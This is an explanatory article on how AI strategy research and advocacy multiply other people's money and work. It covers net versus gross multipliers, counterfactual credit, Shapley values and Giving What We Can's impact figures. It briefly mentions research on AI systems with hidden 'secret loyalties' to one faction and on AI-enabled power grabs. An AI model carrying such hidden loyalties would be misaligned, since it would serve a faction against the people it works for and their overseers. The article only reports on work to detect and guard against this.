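# Multipliers in AI strategy research: how research and advocacy redirect other people's money and work

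## What is a multiplier in AI strategy research?

AI strategy research is the study of how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI: what to expect, what matters most, and who should do what. Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) gave an early definition of the field as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI, including its political, economic, military and ethical sides. At the time, Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed. The field is still tiny, with only dozens of people dedicated to such work on AI, according to *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

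A strategy paper makes AI systems safer only if a funder, an engineer, a company or a legislature does something different because of it. A multiplier measures that effect relative to the effort behind the paper. One person's year of research could achieve far more than a year of safety work if it changes how a hundred other people spend their year, but it could also achieve nothing if they ignore it.

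People can work on the same problem through strategy research, advocacy or direct work. The non-profit Forethought did AI strategy research when it published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, with a list of possible countermeasures. Its plans for 2026, set out in *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), include advocacy, which means work to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a position. Forethought plans to work with AI companies to get them to adopt safeguards against such a power grab. It also plans to help advance technical research on "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve one person or faction. An engineer who builds a detector for secret loyalties is doing direct work, which acts on the problem itself without first having to change someone else's decision. The boundary is slightly blurred, because a detector protects nobody unless a company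 runs it, but the engineer has still produced a working tool, whereas an advocate has nothing to show for a meeting that goes badly.

The gross multiplier is the resources influenced divided by the resources spent on influencing them. The net multiplier is the gain that the influence caused, divided by the value of the same effort put into direct work. If the net multiplier is above 1, influence achieves more than direct work. Gross multipliers are easy to calculate and often very large, but a person choosing a career needs the net multiplier, which can be small even when the gross multiplier is in the hundreds.

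### Person-years and dollars

Some influence redirects money and some redirects people's work, so comparing them requires a common unit. The person-year, one person's full-time work for a year, works well enough. Statisticians already measure research work this way. Statistics Finland's *R&D in full-time equivalents (FTE)* defines a year of full-time work as about 35 hours a week, with four to six weeks of holiday. Two people who each spend half their time on research for a year contribute one person-year in total.

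You can convert money into person-years by dividing it by the full cost of employing someone for a year. Forethought's baseline budget for 2026 is $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or about $317,000 each. That is much more than a salary because it also covers programmes and overheads. With the $5.1 million budget it hopes for, Forethought would have 16.02 staff, so the extra million dollars would pay for about three more people at $324,000 each. At a round $320,000 per person-year, a $10 million grant is worth about 31 person-years.

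Converting money into person-years is imprecise. An employer that pays higher salaries gets fewer person-years from the same grant, and a grant spent on computing power pays for none. The unit also treats every year of work as equal, though years of research clearly differ in value.

### Redirecting and adding

Suppose a funder plans to give $1 million to a decent safety project, and a strategy researcher persuades the funder to give it to one that does 25% more good per dollar. Total safety funding stays the same, but the world gains what an extra $250,000 would have achieved at the original project, and the researcher can take credit only for that gain. Now suppose the researcher instead persuades a donor to fund the original project rather than buy a $1 million yacht. The researcher can then count all or nearly all of the $1 million, because buying the yacht would not have improved safety.

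Redirection means changing how people spend money or work that they would have spent anyway. Its value is the difference between the new use and the old one. The old use is part of the counterfactual (what would have happened without the work in question). It is easy to forget because people can see the money that moved but usually not the project that lost it. If the researcher is wrong and the new use is worse than the old one, redirection does harm, and the more persuasive the researcher, the greater the harm.

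A small improvement in how money is spent can pay for itself if enough money moves. Katja Grace (2014), in *Cause overview*, estimated that a think tank that had spent about $15 million and shifted $820 million would break even if the shifted spending became 1.8% better (15 divided by 820). The think tank shifted about $55 for each dollar it spent, so its gross multiplier is about 55, but with a 1.8% improvement it would only recover its costs.

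### Christiano and Grace on choosing causes

The argument for multipliers began as an argument about charity within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. In 2013 and 2014 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, argued that the best cause to fund might be research on which causes to fund. This research is called cause prioritisation, and a cause is a broad area such as global health or risks from AI. Grace, then a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the idea at length.

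Grace's report, *Cause prioritization research* (2014), draws on conversations with eight people. Grace warned that many of them belonged to the same young movement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The published interview with Christiano, one of the eight, discloses that he was Grace's partner.

The central calculation is short. Americans gave a little over $300 billion to charity in 2012. Grace supposed that $5 million of research could produce recommendations that improved the impact of 0.1% of that giving by 5%, and that the improvement lasted ten years:

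- 0.1% of $300 billion is $300 million a year.
- Over ten years that is $3 billion.
- 5% of $3 billion is $150 million.

So $5 million of research would do as much good as $150 million of extra giving, a ratio of 30. The gross multiplier is 600, since the research influences $3 billion. Grace's ratio is lower because she counted only the 5% improvement, which already corrects for redirection.

The ratio of 30 holds only if the research succeeds. Grace states this condition, but the calculation leaves out the chance of failure. If there is a one-in-ten chance that any funder takes the advice, the expected gain drops to $15 million, three times the cost. At one in thirty, the research breaks even. Grace wrote that such research may well go unused, especially when the researchers have no connection with the people who are meant to use it. She suggested, as one possible reason, that so many groups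 want philanthropists' money that philanthropists find it hard to trust any outsider's advice.

The research's advantage also depends on what else the $5 million could have bought. The $150 million is measured in ordinary giving, meaning the kind that the research improves. A donor who already knows of a charity ten times as good could give it the $5 million and do as much good as $50 million of ordinary giving. The research would then do three times as much good as the alternative, rather than thirty times, and with a one-in-ten chance of success it would do less good on average. This doesn't refute Grace, who offered the figures only as not implausible, but it shows how quickly a ratio of 30 can shrink when nobody has measured the inputs.

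Grace guessed that between hundreds of millions and ten billion dollars a year was open to persuasion, so the $300 million in the calculation is toward the low end of her range. To check that the figure was plausible, she noted that it was about a tenth of what the Gates Foundation gave away. Christiano started from a much smaller number. In an email interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (Christiano and Grace, 2014), he said he was quite confident that "at least a few million cause-agnostic dollars a year" responded to good arguments. Cause-agnostic dollars are those whose owners will move them from one cause to another if the evidence favours it.

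With Christiano's floor of $3 million a year and Grace's other figures, a 5% improvement over ten years is worth $1.5 million, less than a third of what the research costs. Christiano could accept such a low floor because he expected much bigger improvements. In a 2014 interview with Pablo Stafforini, *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, he said he would not be at all surprised if his best guess at a charity ten years later were several times more impactful than his best guess that day. If research tripled the value of $3 million a year for ten years, the gain would be $60 million, though that is generous because the tripling would come at the end of ten years of learning, not at the start. A large multiplier can therefore come from slightly improving the use of a lot of money, as in Grace's calculation, or from greatly improving the use of what might at first be very little, as Christiano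 hoped.

His main reason for optimism was longer-term still. He told Grace that prioritisation research was "a very strong contender for best thing to be doing at the moment", but he expected early projects to build a skill rather than find a bargain straight away. People get better at answering a kind of question by answering many of them and seeing what works, and hardly anyone had practised this kind. Researchers had yet to learn what to ask about a cause, whom to consult and for how long, how to combine the views of experts who disagree, and how confident an answer they could expect. Early work would mostly teach them these things, and the benefits would come later, once philanthropists as a group were far better informed.

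This is a reasonable belief about a new field, but it is hard to test, since a project that moves no money can still count as practice. Practice also takes time. Christiano told Stafforini that a donor who expects to choose much better in ten years should generally wait and give then, or, better still, spend money on learning faster if that is possible. He dismissed the objection that some of today's problems will be gone by then, because he saw no sign that the world was running out of problems. That seems right for charity in general, but it is less reassuring for AI, where the decisions that strategy research is supposed to inform may all be made within a few years. *Research on how to navigate the transition*, a funding request from Forethought, lists being too slow among the most likely ways for Forethought's own work to fail.

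### From charity to AI

By 2017 people were making a similar argument about AI, but with a different mechanism. Flynn thought that badly defined questions were holding up the whole field. For example, nobody could say with any confidence whether governments should pay for more AI research or set up a national laboratory, so people who were ready to work on policy had nothing definite to push for. Flynn argued that a researcher who cleared up even a small part of the confusion would have "massive multiplicative effects" by creating work for dozens or hundreds of others. This is closer to adding work than redirecting it, because the people waiting could not yet contribute much. His essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed", and it contains no estimate of how much work any past research had opened up.

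More recent claims are at least specific about which decisions changed. Forethought's *Donate*, a fundraising page, reports that 80,000 Hours called Forethought's research one of the main influences on its new ranking of the world's most pressing problems. The page also credits the research with leading to a venture capital fund for AI safety, and says Forethought is advising staff at leading AI companies. In a comment on the funding request, the safety researcher Ethan Perez wrote that Forethought's work had raised several research areas that he and some collaborators had not considered or prioritised before.

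These are good examples of influence, and the distinction between redirecting and adding applies to each of them. Perez was already doing safety research, so the gain is how much better the new topics are than the ones he would have worked on otherwise. The venture fund may be closer to an addition, if its investors would otherwise have backed companies with no bearing on safety. A harder problem, raised by a critic commenting on the same funding request, is that publications, podcast views and influence among like-minded researchers do not show that any real-world risk has gone down. The critic is right, and the same objection applies to nearly everything anyone has measured in this area. A changed ranking is evidence that people listened, but it is much harder to establish whether they were right to listen.

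Strategy researchers are also some distance from the people with power. 80,000 Hours concedes that they will probably be less involved in policy circles than AI governance specialists, and have less say over the technology than safety researchers inside the big AI companies. Much of their influence has to pass through other people. Their work can influence funders, the grantmakers who find and investigate projects on funders' behalf, and people choosing a career or a problem to work on. Companies may adopt their ideas as internal rules, and legislatures may write them into law. Researchers can also contribute to public debate through books, surveys, forecasts and open letters, often with no particular decision-maker in mind.

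## How is a multiplier calculated?

Suppose a researcher spends a year on a report that tries to persuade an AI company to move 100 of its safety staff to a more useful line of research. The cost, C, is one person-year. The work the report could influence, R, is 100 person-years per year. If the staff would stay on the new research for two years before the company's priorities changed again, T, the time the change lasts, is two years. The gross multiplier, R × T / C, is 200.

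The company may well ignore the report. Call the chance that the report changes the decision p, and suppose that p is 5%. The researcher can then expect to move 10 person-years rather than 200. Some of those would have moved anyway, perhaps because a manager inside the company was already making the same argument. If s, the share that would not have changed anyway, is one half, 5 person-years remain. The staff were also doing something useful before, so the researcher can claim only the improvement. Call the proportional gain in value g. If a year on the new research is worth 50% more than a year on the old, g is 0.5, and moving 5 person-years adds as much value as 2.5 extra person-years of the old research. The whole calculation is:

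net multiplier = p × R × T × s × g / C = 0.05 × 100 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1 = 2.5

(Grace's $5 million calculation is the same formula with p and s both set to 1.)

The 2.5 is an average over a 95% chance that the researcher achieves nothing and a 5% chance of a gain worth 50 person-years.

If you set the net multiplier to 1 and solve for p, you get the break-even probability, C / (R × T × s × g). Here that is 1/50, or 2%. This is often the most useful number, because someone who can't tell whether the chance of success is 3% or 10% may still be fairly sure it is above 2%. A smaller audience raises the break-even probability. If the company had only ten people to move, the report would need a 20% chance of success to break even.

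Because the factors multiply, modest errors compound quickly. If p, s and g are each half of what the researcher guessed, the net multiplier is about 0.3 rather than 2.5, and the researcher should have done safety work instead.

### Choosing the yardstick

The 2.5 is measured in years of the research the company's staff were doing before. It needs no adjustment only if the researcher's own direct work would have been about as valuable as the staff's earlier work. If the researcher could have done safety work twice as valuable, the 2.5 is divided by two, giving 1.25.

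This correction can be much larger. Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* is the closest published counterpart to the formula and uses nearly the same inputs. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that tries to improve how philanthropists spend their money. In one example, a funder spends $1 million a year on health programmes that cost $1,000 for every disability-adjusted life year (DALY) they avert. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The researchers hope to move the funder to programmes that avert a DALY for $100. They assume a 90% chance of producing a report that recommends a change and a 30% chance that the funder follows it, so p is 27%. They take credit for one year of better spending, and the project costs about $115,000, including time spent finding the funder.

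The gross multiplier is about 9. The research is expected to avert an extra 2,262 DALYs, about 20 times the 115 that the researchers' $115,000 would have averted if they had given it to the funder's existing programmes. But no careful donor would choose those programmes. According to Rethink Priorities, the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, avert a DALY for between $50 and $100. At that rate, $115,000 would avert between 1,150 and 2,300 DALYs, so the net multiplier compared with giving to those charities is between about 1 and 2.

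### How long the credit lasts

T and s are hard to estimate because they describe something nobody observed. Rethink Priorities combine them into a single input, the "years of counterfactual credit", which is how long the funder would have taken to reach the same decision some other way. They think this could be less than half a year for some funders and more than five years for others. It might also vary a lot for a single funder, who might have made most changes within a year or two but not thought of a few others for 10 or 20 years. They also caution against taking even the funder's own estimate literally. Doubling the years of credit doubles the result, so a reasonable range for this input can easily produce results both above and below break-even.

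If T is estimated this way, s should be 1. The years of credit already exclude the time after the change would have happened anyway, so halving the result would make the same adjustment twice.

Changing course also takes money and time, which Rethink Priorities list among the things their model leaves out. A funder may have to pay exit grants, hire new staff and find new organisations to support. People who change research topics mostly lose time, and the loss can be severe. In the example above, a person who spends two years on research that is 50% more valuable produces 3 units of value rather than 2, a gain of 1. If that person spends the first six months learning the new topic, they produce only 2.25 units in the remaining 18 months. The gain falls from 1 to 0.25, and the net multiplier from 2.5 to about 0.6. It may therefore not be worth asking people to switch for a small improvement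 that lasts only a couple of years.

### Pointing people the wrong way

If the new research is worse than the old, g is negative, and a larger R increases the loss. Suppose the company moves 1,000 people instead of 100, and the new research is worth 50% less than the old. With p, T and s as before, the net multiplier is −25, so the researcher would have done far better to do nothing.

A researcher doesn't know the sign of g in advance and has to average over the possibilities. The spreadsheet version of Rethink Priorities' model does this by including the probability that the advice favours the better programme. This is set at 99% when the new programme looks ten times as cost-effective as the old one, but at 95% in an example where the cost per DALY would fall from $1.50 to $1. In the calculation, a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, so a 5% chance of error removes 10% of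 the expected gain, and a 25% chance removes half.

That symmetry may be too optimistic. The philosophy paper *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) points out that effective altruists' arguments for thinking that a few interventions do vastly more good than the rest can also support thinking that a few do vastly more harm. If so, a researcher who is usually right can still do harm on average. For example, a 90% chance of a 50% improvement and a 10% chance of a loss ten times as large give an expected g slightly below zero.

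The size of g also depends heavily on whom the researcher advises. Abraham Rowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, compared two ways to move $1 million. One adviser persuades a careful donor to switch from a programme that produces 95 units of value per dollar to one that produces 105. Another persuades an ordinary foundation to switch from a useless programme to one that produces 10. Both advisers have added 10 million units, although the second programme is far worse than anything the careful donor would consider. (The second gain can't be written as a percentage, because the old value was zero. In such cases you have to compare the absolute gain with what a year of direct work produces.)

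Rowe thinks that advisers give too little attention to ordinary foundations. Sam Roth, commenting on the post, added that advisers are more likely to move money the wrong way when the donor was already choosing carefully, which strengthens the argument. Caroline Mills, a fundraiser with ten years' experience, largely agreed but replied that shifting an ordinary philanthropist's giving is very difficult and rarely succeeds, because it is a complex personal decision and much of what shapes it is hard to influence. Most fundraisers Mills knows still attempt it, and do it well. In the formula, careful donors have a high p and a low g, while ordinary foundations have a low p and a high g. An AI strategy researcher faces the same choice between advising funders who already care about AI safety and trying to interest a foundation that has never considered it. The second option can be worthwhile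 despite its low p, but only if g is large.

### Average and marginal multipliers

An organisation's record gives its average multiplier. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more researcher needs the marginal multiplier, which is what that researcher would add. Suppose ten researchers together redirect 500 person-years, for an average gross multiplier of 50. If an eleventh would raise the total to 505, the marginal gross multiplier is 5. If s and g are both one half, the net multiplier is 12.5 for the first ten researchers but only 1.25 for the eleventh.

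There are good reasons to expect the marginal figure to be lower. Researchers tend to start with the decisions that are easiest to improve, and Rethink Priorities note that the chance of finding something better probably falls as the funder's current choices improve. An average can also rest on one lucky success that the organisation is unlikely to repeat. However, the marginal figure could be higher if a group spent its first years building a reputation and making contacts, because those years lower its average but the eleventh researcher benefits from them without having to repeat that work.

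### Founders Pledge's three factors

Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, uses a shorter formula to evaluate charities whose main work is raising money for other charities. Flynn-Do (2022), in *Giving Multipliers*, sets it out:

net multiplier = gross multiplier × labour factor × quality factor

The gross multiplier is the money a charity caused people to give, divided by its operating expenses. A charity that spends $10 and causes $100 of donations has a gross multiplier of 10. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "gross", since it leaves out donations people would have made anyway.

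The labour factor accounts for the good that staff could have done elsewhere. Their salaries are already included in the expenses, but a talented fundraiser might have earned more in another job and donated the money, or done other valuable work. Flynn-Do assumes that this lost good is worth about twice the person's salary, but only for staff who are trying to do as much good as possible. The model uses the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate part of one's income, as a rough sign of who those staff are. The labour factor is 1 / (1 + 2 × the share of staff who have taken the pledge). If 70% have taken it, the factor is 1 / 2.4, or about 0.42.

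The quality factor is the average quality of the programmes that receive the money, on a scale where 1 means as good as the best opportunities that still need funding. If $30 goes to programmes rated 1, $50 to programmes rated 0.5 and $20 to programmes rated 0.1, the quality factor is 0.57. The net multiplier is 10 × 0.42 × 0.57 = 2.394. Flynn-Do warns that estimates like this could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Founders Pledge therefore reports only broad categories and doesn't distinguish a multiplier of 10 from one of 12.

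The gross multiplier includes R, T and s. There is no separate p because the money in a track record has already moved, but Founders Pledge does use one when it forecasts the next three years. The labour factor increases C. In the example, every dollar of expenses counts as $2.40. This serves the same purpose as dividing by the value of the researcher's own direct work.

The quality factor corresponds to g but differs from it, because Flynn-Do assumes that the money would otherwise have done negligible good. The model therefore doesn't subtract the value of the old use from the value of the new one. This is reasonable for a charity that raises money from the general public, but it would badly mislead a strategy researcher who moves money from one AI safety project to another. If the $100 in the example would otherwise have gone to programmes rated 0.5, the gain in quality is 0.07 rather than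 0.57, and the net multiplier drops from 2.4 to 0.3.

### Who gets the credit?

Suppose a researcher identifies a neglected problem, a grantmaker finds a team to work on it, and a donor gives the team $10 million. If any of the three had done nothing, the team would not have received the money. Each can truthfully claim to have caused $10 million of funding, so their claims add up to $30 million.

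Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, argued that reported multipliers can hide a loss. If four organisations each spend $500 recruiting the same donor, who then gives $1,000, each can report that it raised two dollars per dollar spent. Together, however, they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

The opposing view is that each claim is correct and the only mistake is to add them up. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends this view by spelling out the comparisons. To find the researcher's impact, you compare the real world with one in which the researcher did nothing and the other two responded however they would have. To find the impact of all three together, you compare the real world with one in which none of them acted, and the difference is $10 million. Because these comparisons are different, the individual impacts need not add up to the joint impact.

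The logic is sound, but it doesn't settle which organisations a donor should fund. A reply to Joey gives an example in which GiveWell spends $6 on research, a fundraising charity spends $6 on publicising it, and the two together raise $10. Neither could have raised anything alone. If the research will happen regardless, paying $6 for the publicity is a good deal. If GiveWell does the research only because it expects the publicity, the donor should fund neither, because the two would spend $12 to raise $10. A donor rich enough to pay for both should evaluate them as a pair. So the plain counterfactual gives the right answer, provided the donor considers how everyone else will respond.

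The same commenters doubted that organisations claim all the credit. One from 80,000 Hours wrote that the organisation rarely claims more than 30% of the impact when someone changes career, and usually assumes the person would have made the same change 0.5 to 4 years later. Another, who had evaluated policy campaigns, had asked organisations how much credit they deserved and found answers like "40%" impossible to interpret. Asking when the policy would have changed without them worked better. That question is also much better for a strategy researcher, because the answer is a number of years that can be used as T in the formula.

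### The Shapley value

Some people prefer shares of credit that add up to the total. The standard method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who explained it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). You imagine the parties arriving one at a time in a random order, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds to what the earlier arrivals could have achieved. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

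When the researcher, the grantmaker and the donor are all necessary, the grant happens only once all three have joined, so the last to join gets credit for the whole grant. They can join in six orders, and each is last in two of them. Averaged over the six orders, each gets credit for a third of the $10 million.

Now suppose there is no grantmaker, and the donor needs advice from only one of two researchers, Ann and Ben, who would have given the same advice.

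| Order of arrival | Who makes the grant possible |
|---|---|
| Donor, Ann, Ben | Ann |
| Donor, Ben, Ann | Ben |
| Ann, donor, Ben | Donor |
| Ben, donor, Ann | Donor |
| Ann, Ben, donor | Donor |
| Ben, Ann, donor | Donor |

The donor gets 4/6 of the credit, about $6.7 million, and each researcher gets 1/6, about $1.7 million. Shapley found the same shares in a market where one trader has a right-hand glove, two have left-hand gloves, and only a pair is worth anything. The scarcer party gets a larger share. With eight interchangeable researchers, the donor would get 89% and each researcher 1.4%.

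The result of the worked example depends on the method. If the researcher was one of three necessary parties, the net multiplier is 2.5 by the plain counterfactual, but about 0.8 after taking a one-third share. If the researcher was one of two interchangeable researchers, the plain counterfactual gives zero, because the other would have done the job, while a one-sixth share gives 0.4.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued for using these shares to decide what to do. Suppose two donors with $1,000 each can either jointly fund a project worth 15 units or each fund a separate project worth 10. If both give to the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, which looks better than 10, but the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Each donor's half share of the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who care about their Shapley value will choose the separate projects.

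Plain counterfactuals can also give everyone too little credit or blame. Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual impact of zero on the invention of calculus, since each would have invented it without the other. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage. Each of the ten can correctly say that the damage would have happened anyway, while the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* also supports Shapley's method, calling it "indisputably correct" where people cooperate.

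One objection to dividing credit into shares rests on a double-counting mistake. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that nobody would vote if they thought in terms of shares. If ten million people elect the better candidate by a single vote, and her victory is worth $10 billion, each voter's share is $1,000. The essay multiplies this by the tiny chance of casting a decisive vote and gets a fraction of a cent. As a commenter pointed out, the $1,000 already allows for the other voters, so multiplying by that chance counts them twice. Without that step, each voter's share is still $1,000, which is a good reason to spend five minutes voting.

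Redundancy is a bigger problem for the Shapley value. One of the replies to Joey imagined 100 organisations campaigning for a policy when any 50 would have been enough. Each gets 1% of the credit, which may be a lot if the policy is important, but a donor who funds one more changes nothing. Similarly, an AI strategy researcher who writes a paper that three other groups are about to publish gets a share of the credit without changing anything.

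The Shapley value also leads to bad choices if you apply it to decisions that are already final. If one of Sempere's two donors has irrevocably given $1,000 to the joint project, the other should complete it, because that adds 15 units rather than 10. You can get this answer from the Shapley value by treating the earlier gift as part of the background, but then the second donor gets credit for all 15 units, which is the same as the counterfactual value. In practice, few commitments are completely final. Large funders give every year and watch what others do, and if each waits for another to pay first, good projects will go unfunded.

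The result also depends on who counts as a party. Sempere describes a small charity that reminds parents to use a government vaccination programme, which leads to 500,000 more vaccinations for $100,000. If the government is one party, the charity gets credit for half the vaccinations, at a cost of $0.40 each. If the same government is counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for one eleventh, at $2.20 each. AI policy has the same problem, because a company's decision could be counted as the act of one company, or of its chief executive, its board and a dozen managers. The calculation also gets harder as the list of parties grows. Twenty parties can form more than a million groups, and somebody would have to estimate what each group could have achieved.

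A person deciding how to spend a year wants to know what their choice will change, so the plain counterfactual is the better guide, as long as it includes how other people will react. Shapley values are more useful for judging a whole field after the fact, or for noticing that several organisations are each justifying their budget with the same $10 million.

### When one funder's grant frees another's money

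How other funders react to a gift matters most when they are considering the same projects. Flynn-Do gives the example of a charity that can use $100 and has a rich benefactor who will cover whatever is missing. If somebody else gives $50, the charity still ends up with $100, and the benefactor has $50 left over. The effect of the gift is whatever the benefactor does with that $50. Charity evaluators call this "funging", from "fungible".

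A gift can also attract money. GiveWell (2024) uses wedding presents to explain the difference between freeing other people's money and attracting it. If a guest buys the toaster you were going to buy, you can spend your money on something else. If other guests have bought six of the twelve sets of cutlery on the list, you may buy the other six so that the couple have enough for a dinner party.

In Sempere's first example, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on mosquito nets. Otherwise, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on those nets, and it now spends that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's impact is $1 million, minus $500,000 for the nets the government no longer buys, plus $250,000 for what it funds instead, or $750,000. In the opposite case, the foundation's commitment persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it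 would have spent on something half as good. The impact is then $1 million, plus $400,000 for the added nets, minus $200,000 for what the Gates Foundation no longer funds, or $1.2 million.

If funders agree about everything and coordinate perfectly, the effect is complete. Flynn-Do models them as a single agent working down a list of projects from best to worst until the money runs out. An outside donor who pays for a project near the top of the list only frees money for the first project below the cut-off, so the donation is worth as much as that project, however good the one it paid for. Flynn-Do says that real funders disagree, miss opportunities and sometimes refuse to fund a charity's whole budget, so the effect is usually partial.

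A strategy researcher can lose most of a multiplier this way. Suppose the report in the worked example had moved a donor's money to a project 50% better than the old one. If another funder would have paid for that project anyway, and instead spends the money on something only 10% better than the donor's old project, g is 0.1 rather than 0.5, and the net multiplier falls from 2.5 to 0.5. This is probably common where a few funders dominate, and Rowe mentions having worked at charities that often got 80% or more of their money from one source.

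A donation's effect on other funders is hard to measure. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes adjustments for donations that might crowd out other funders. One reason for them was that other funders had paid for some of the net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but didn't fund. In a later review of its own weaknesses, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, GiveWell gave itself five out of ten for its work on how its decisions affect other funders. It had commissioned a $197,000 external review of the question but postponed most of its other work on it because cuts to American aid had become more urgent.

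## How large are the multipliers that have been measured?

Multipliers are easiest to measure at organisations that raise money for other charities, because the donations are recorded. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, publishes the most detailed figures. According to its *2025 Impact evaluation*, it spent $2.3 million in 2025 and caused $16 million of donations to highly effective charities, or about $7 for every dollar spent. The equivalent figure was $6 for 2023–2024 and $30 for 2020–2022. All three figures leave out money that people would have given anyway.

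### How Giving What We Can counts the donations it caused

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, shows the whole calculation for those two years. It begins with the $66.7 million that pledgers recorded as donated. Whitfield left out four people who each averaged more than $1 million a year, because a survey of major donors found no evidence that Giving What We Can had affected what people at that level gave. Three corrections follow:

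- Pledgers don't record everything they give. Surveys suggested that actual donations were 114% of recorded ones.
- Only about 77% of the money went to charities that Whitfield could confidently call highly effective.
- Many pledgers would have given anyway. Based on what they said in surveys, Whitfield credited Giving What We Can with 33% of the donations.

This leaves $19.3 million. That figure excludes future donations from people who pledged in 2023 and 2024, so Whitfield also made a second estimate. The average new pledger will donate about $100,000 before retiring. Discounting future donations by 3.5% a year reduces this to $61,000, and the corrections for effectiveness and for giving that would have happened anyway reduce it to about $15,000. With 1,347 more pledgers than before, and a little extra from people on trial pledges, the total is $21.6 million. Whitfield averaged the two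 estimates because adding them would, over the years, count the same donations once when people pledge and again when they pay.

People who haven't pledged can also donate through Giving What We Can's website. Whitfield excluded about $20 million of these donations, 45% of the total, because the largest of these donors said the organisation had very little influence on how much they gave. After similar corrections, the rest came to $7 million.

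The last step accounts for what the staff could have done elsewhere. Whitfield assumed they could have earned twice as much in another job and donated half of that income, and treated the organisation's entire spending as salaries. The forgone donations therefore equal the budget.

| | Best guess | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Donations caused through pledges | $20.4 million | $8.4 million |
| Other donations caused | $7.0 million | $3.1 million |
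| Minus what staff could have donated | $3.9 million | $7.9 million |
| Net gain | $23.5 million | $3.7 million |
| Spending | $3.9 million | $3.9 million |
| Multiplier | 6.0 | 0.9 |

Before any corrections, but still excluding the four largest pledgers, recorded donations came to about $110 million, a gross multiplier of 28. The largest correction is for money people would have given anyway. It is also the least certain, because it relies on people's own accounts of why they gave. Respondents may misremember or want to please the organisation asking. If the true shares were half what Whitfield estimated, the multiplier would be about 2.5.

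The conservative column uses the value that a reasonable sceptic might choose for each input. Whitfield considers the result a lower bound, since the multiplier would be that low only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. Most of the multiplier's fall from 6.0 to 0.9 comes from lower estimates of the donations caused. About a fifth comes from assuming that the staff could have earned four times their salaries rather than twice. Assuming twice would raise the conservative multiplier to about 1.9.

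### Why the figure fell from 30 to 6

The largest single reason for the lower multiplier is that annual spending rose from about $760,000 to $2 million, partly because of one-off expenses when Giving What We Can separated from its parent organisation. Whitfield estimates that the multiplier would have been about 17 if spending had stayed at the old level. Recruitment also slowed, from around 1,200 new pledges a year to 700.

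The rest of the fall comes from correcting the method, and some of that correction should apply to the 30 as well. In its evaluation of 2020–2022, Giving What We Can had found, to its surprise, that the average pledger gave slightly more each year, even assuming that people who stopped recording donations gave nothing. A commenter on that evaluation worried that people drift away from the pledge, and plotted the organisation's data to show that the share still recording donations kept falling. With more data, Whitfield found that average donations do decline. About 59% of pledgers record a donation in their first year, but only about 30% do after five years. Accounting for this decline alone reduced the estimated value of a pledge by around 35%. Whitfield was also much stricter than the earlier evaluation about excluding large donors.

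So the multiplier of 30 was partly an overestimate and partly a result of the organisation being small and very cheap to run. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* attributes some of the fall to diminishing returns, and says the organisation wants to maximise its total impact rather than its multiplier on a small budget. That is the right aim, because an organisation that turns $4 million into $24 million does more good than one that turns $100,000 into $3 million, although the second has five times the multiplier.

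### Two outside estimates

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studies causes and advises donors, estimated Giving What We Can's marginal multiplier for 2025 in *GWWC’s Giving Multiplier*. Its first published estimate was 13, after correcting an error, and it later revised this to 10. The multiplier ranges from 0, with every important input at its lower bound, to 100, with every input at its upper bound.

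CEARCH assumed that other donors would already have covered 70% of the budget. It divided the budget into ten equal parts and supposed that the first achieves 10 units of good, the second 9, and so on down to 1, or 55 in total. The last three parts achieve 6 of the 55 units, or 11%, so a dollar given at that stage does about a third as much good as the average dollar. CEARCH's researcher admitted this was "definitely not scientific", though Giving What We Can's guess was similar, at 10%.

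It is odd for a marginal estimate of 10 to be higher than an average of 6 or 7. CEARCH first published when Giving What We Can's latest average was 30, and it expected pledgers to keep giving at roughly the same rate for about 30 years. According to one commenter, it also assumed that about 50% of the money was additional, compared with Whitfield's 33%. These differences don't show which estimate is closer to the truth, but donors should be wary of citing the 10 as confirmation of the 6.

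Grilo (2025), in *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, made a narrower change, keeping the organisation's spreadsheet but replacing its forecast of future donations with curves fitted to what each year's new pledgers had given since 2009. The multiplier was then between 8.3 and 9.2, compared with 6.3 when Giving What We Can's own forecast is used alone. One reasonable modelling choice can therefore raise the result by a third to a half. Grilo did not change the survey-based correction, so the recalculation is not evidence that people would have given less without Giving What We Can.

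### Other groups that raise money

Smaller fundraising groups report ratios in the same range, but they don't all count the same thing. *You Should Donate To EA Fundraisers or Community-Builders*, a forum post, estimates that One for the World raised $1.5 million in 2025 at a cost of about $400,000, for a gross multiplier of roughly 3.5. In a comment on the post, Effective Altruism Australia reported moving $9 per dollar spent, or $5 by a conservative estimate. The group calculated both figures itself using Giving What We Can's method, and they exclude money that donors would have given anyway.

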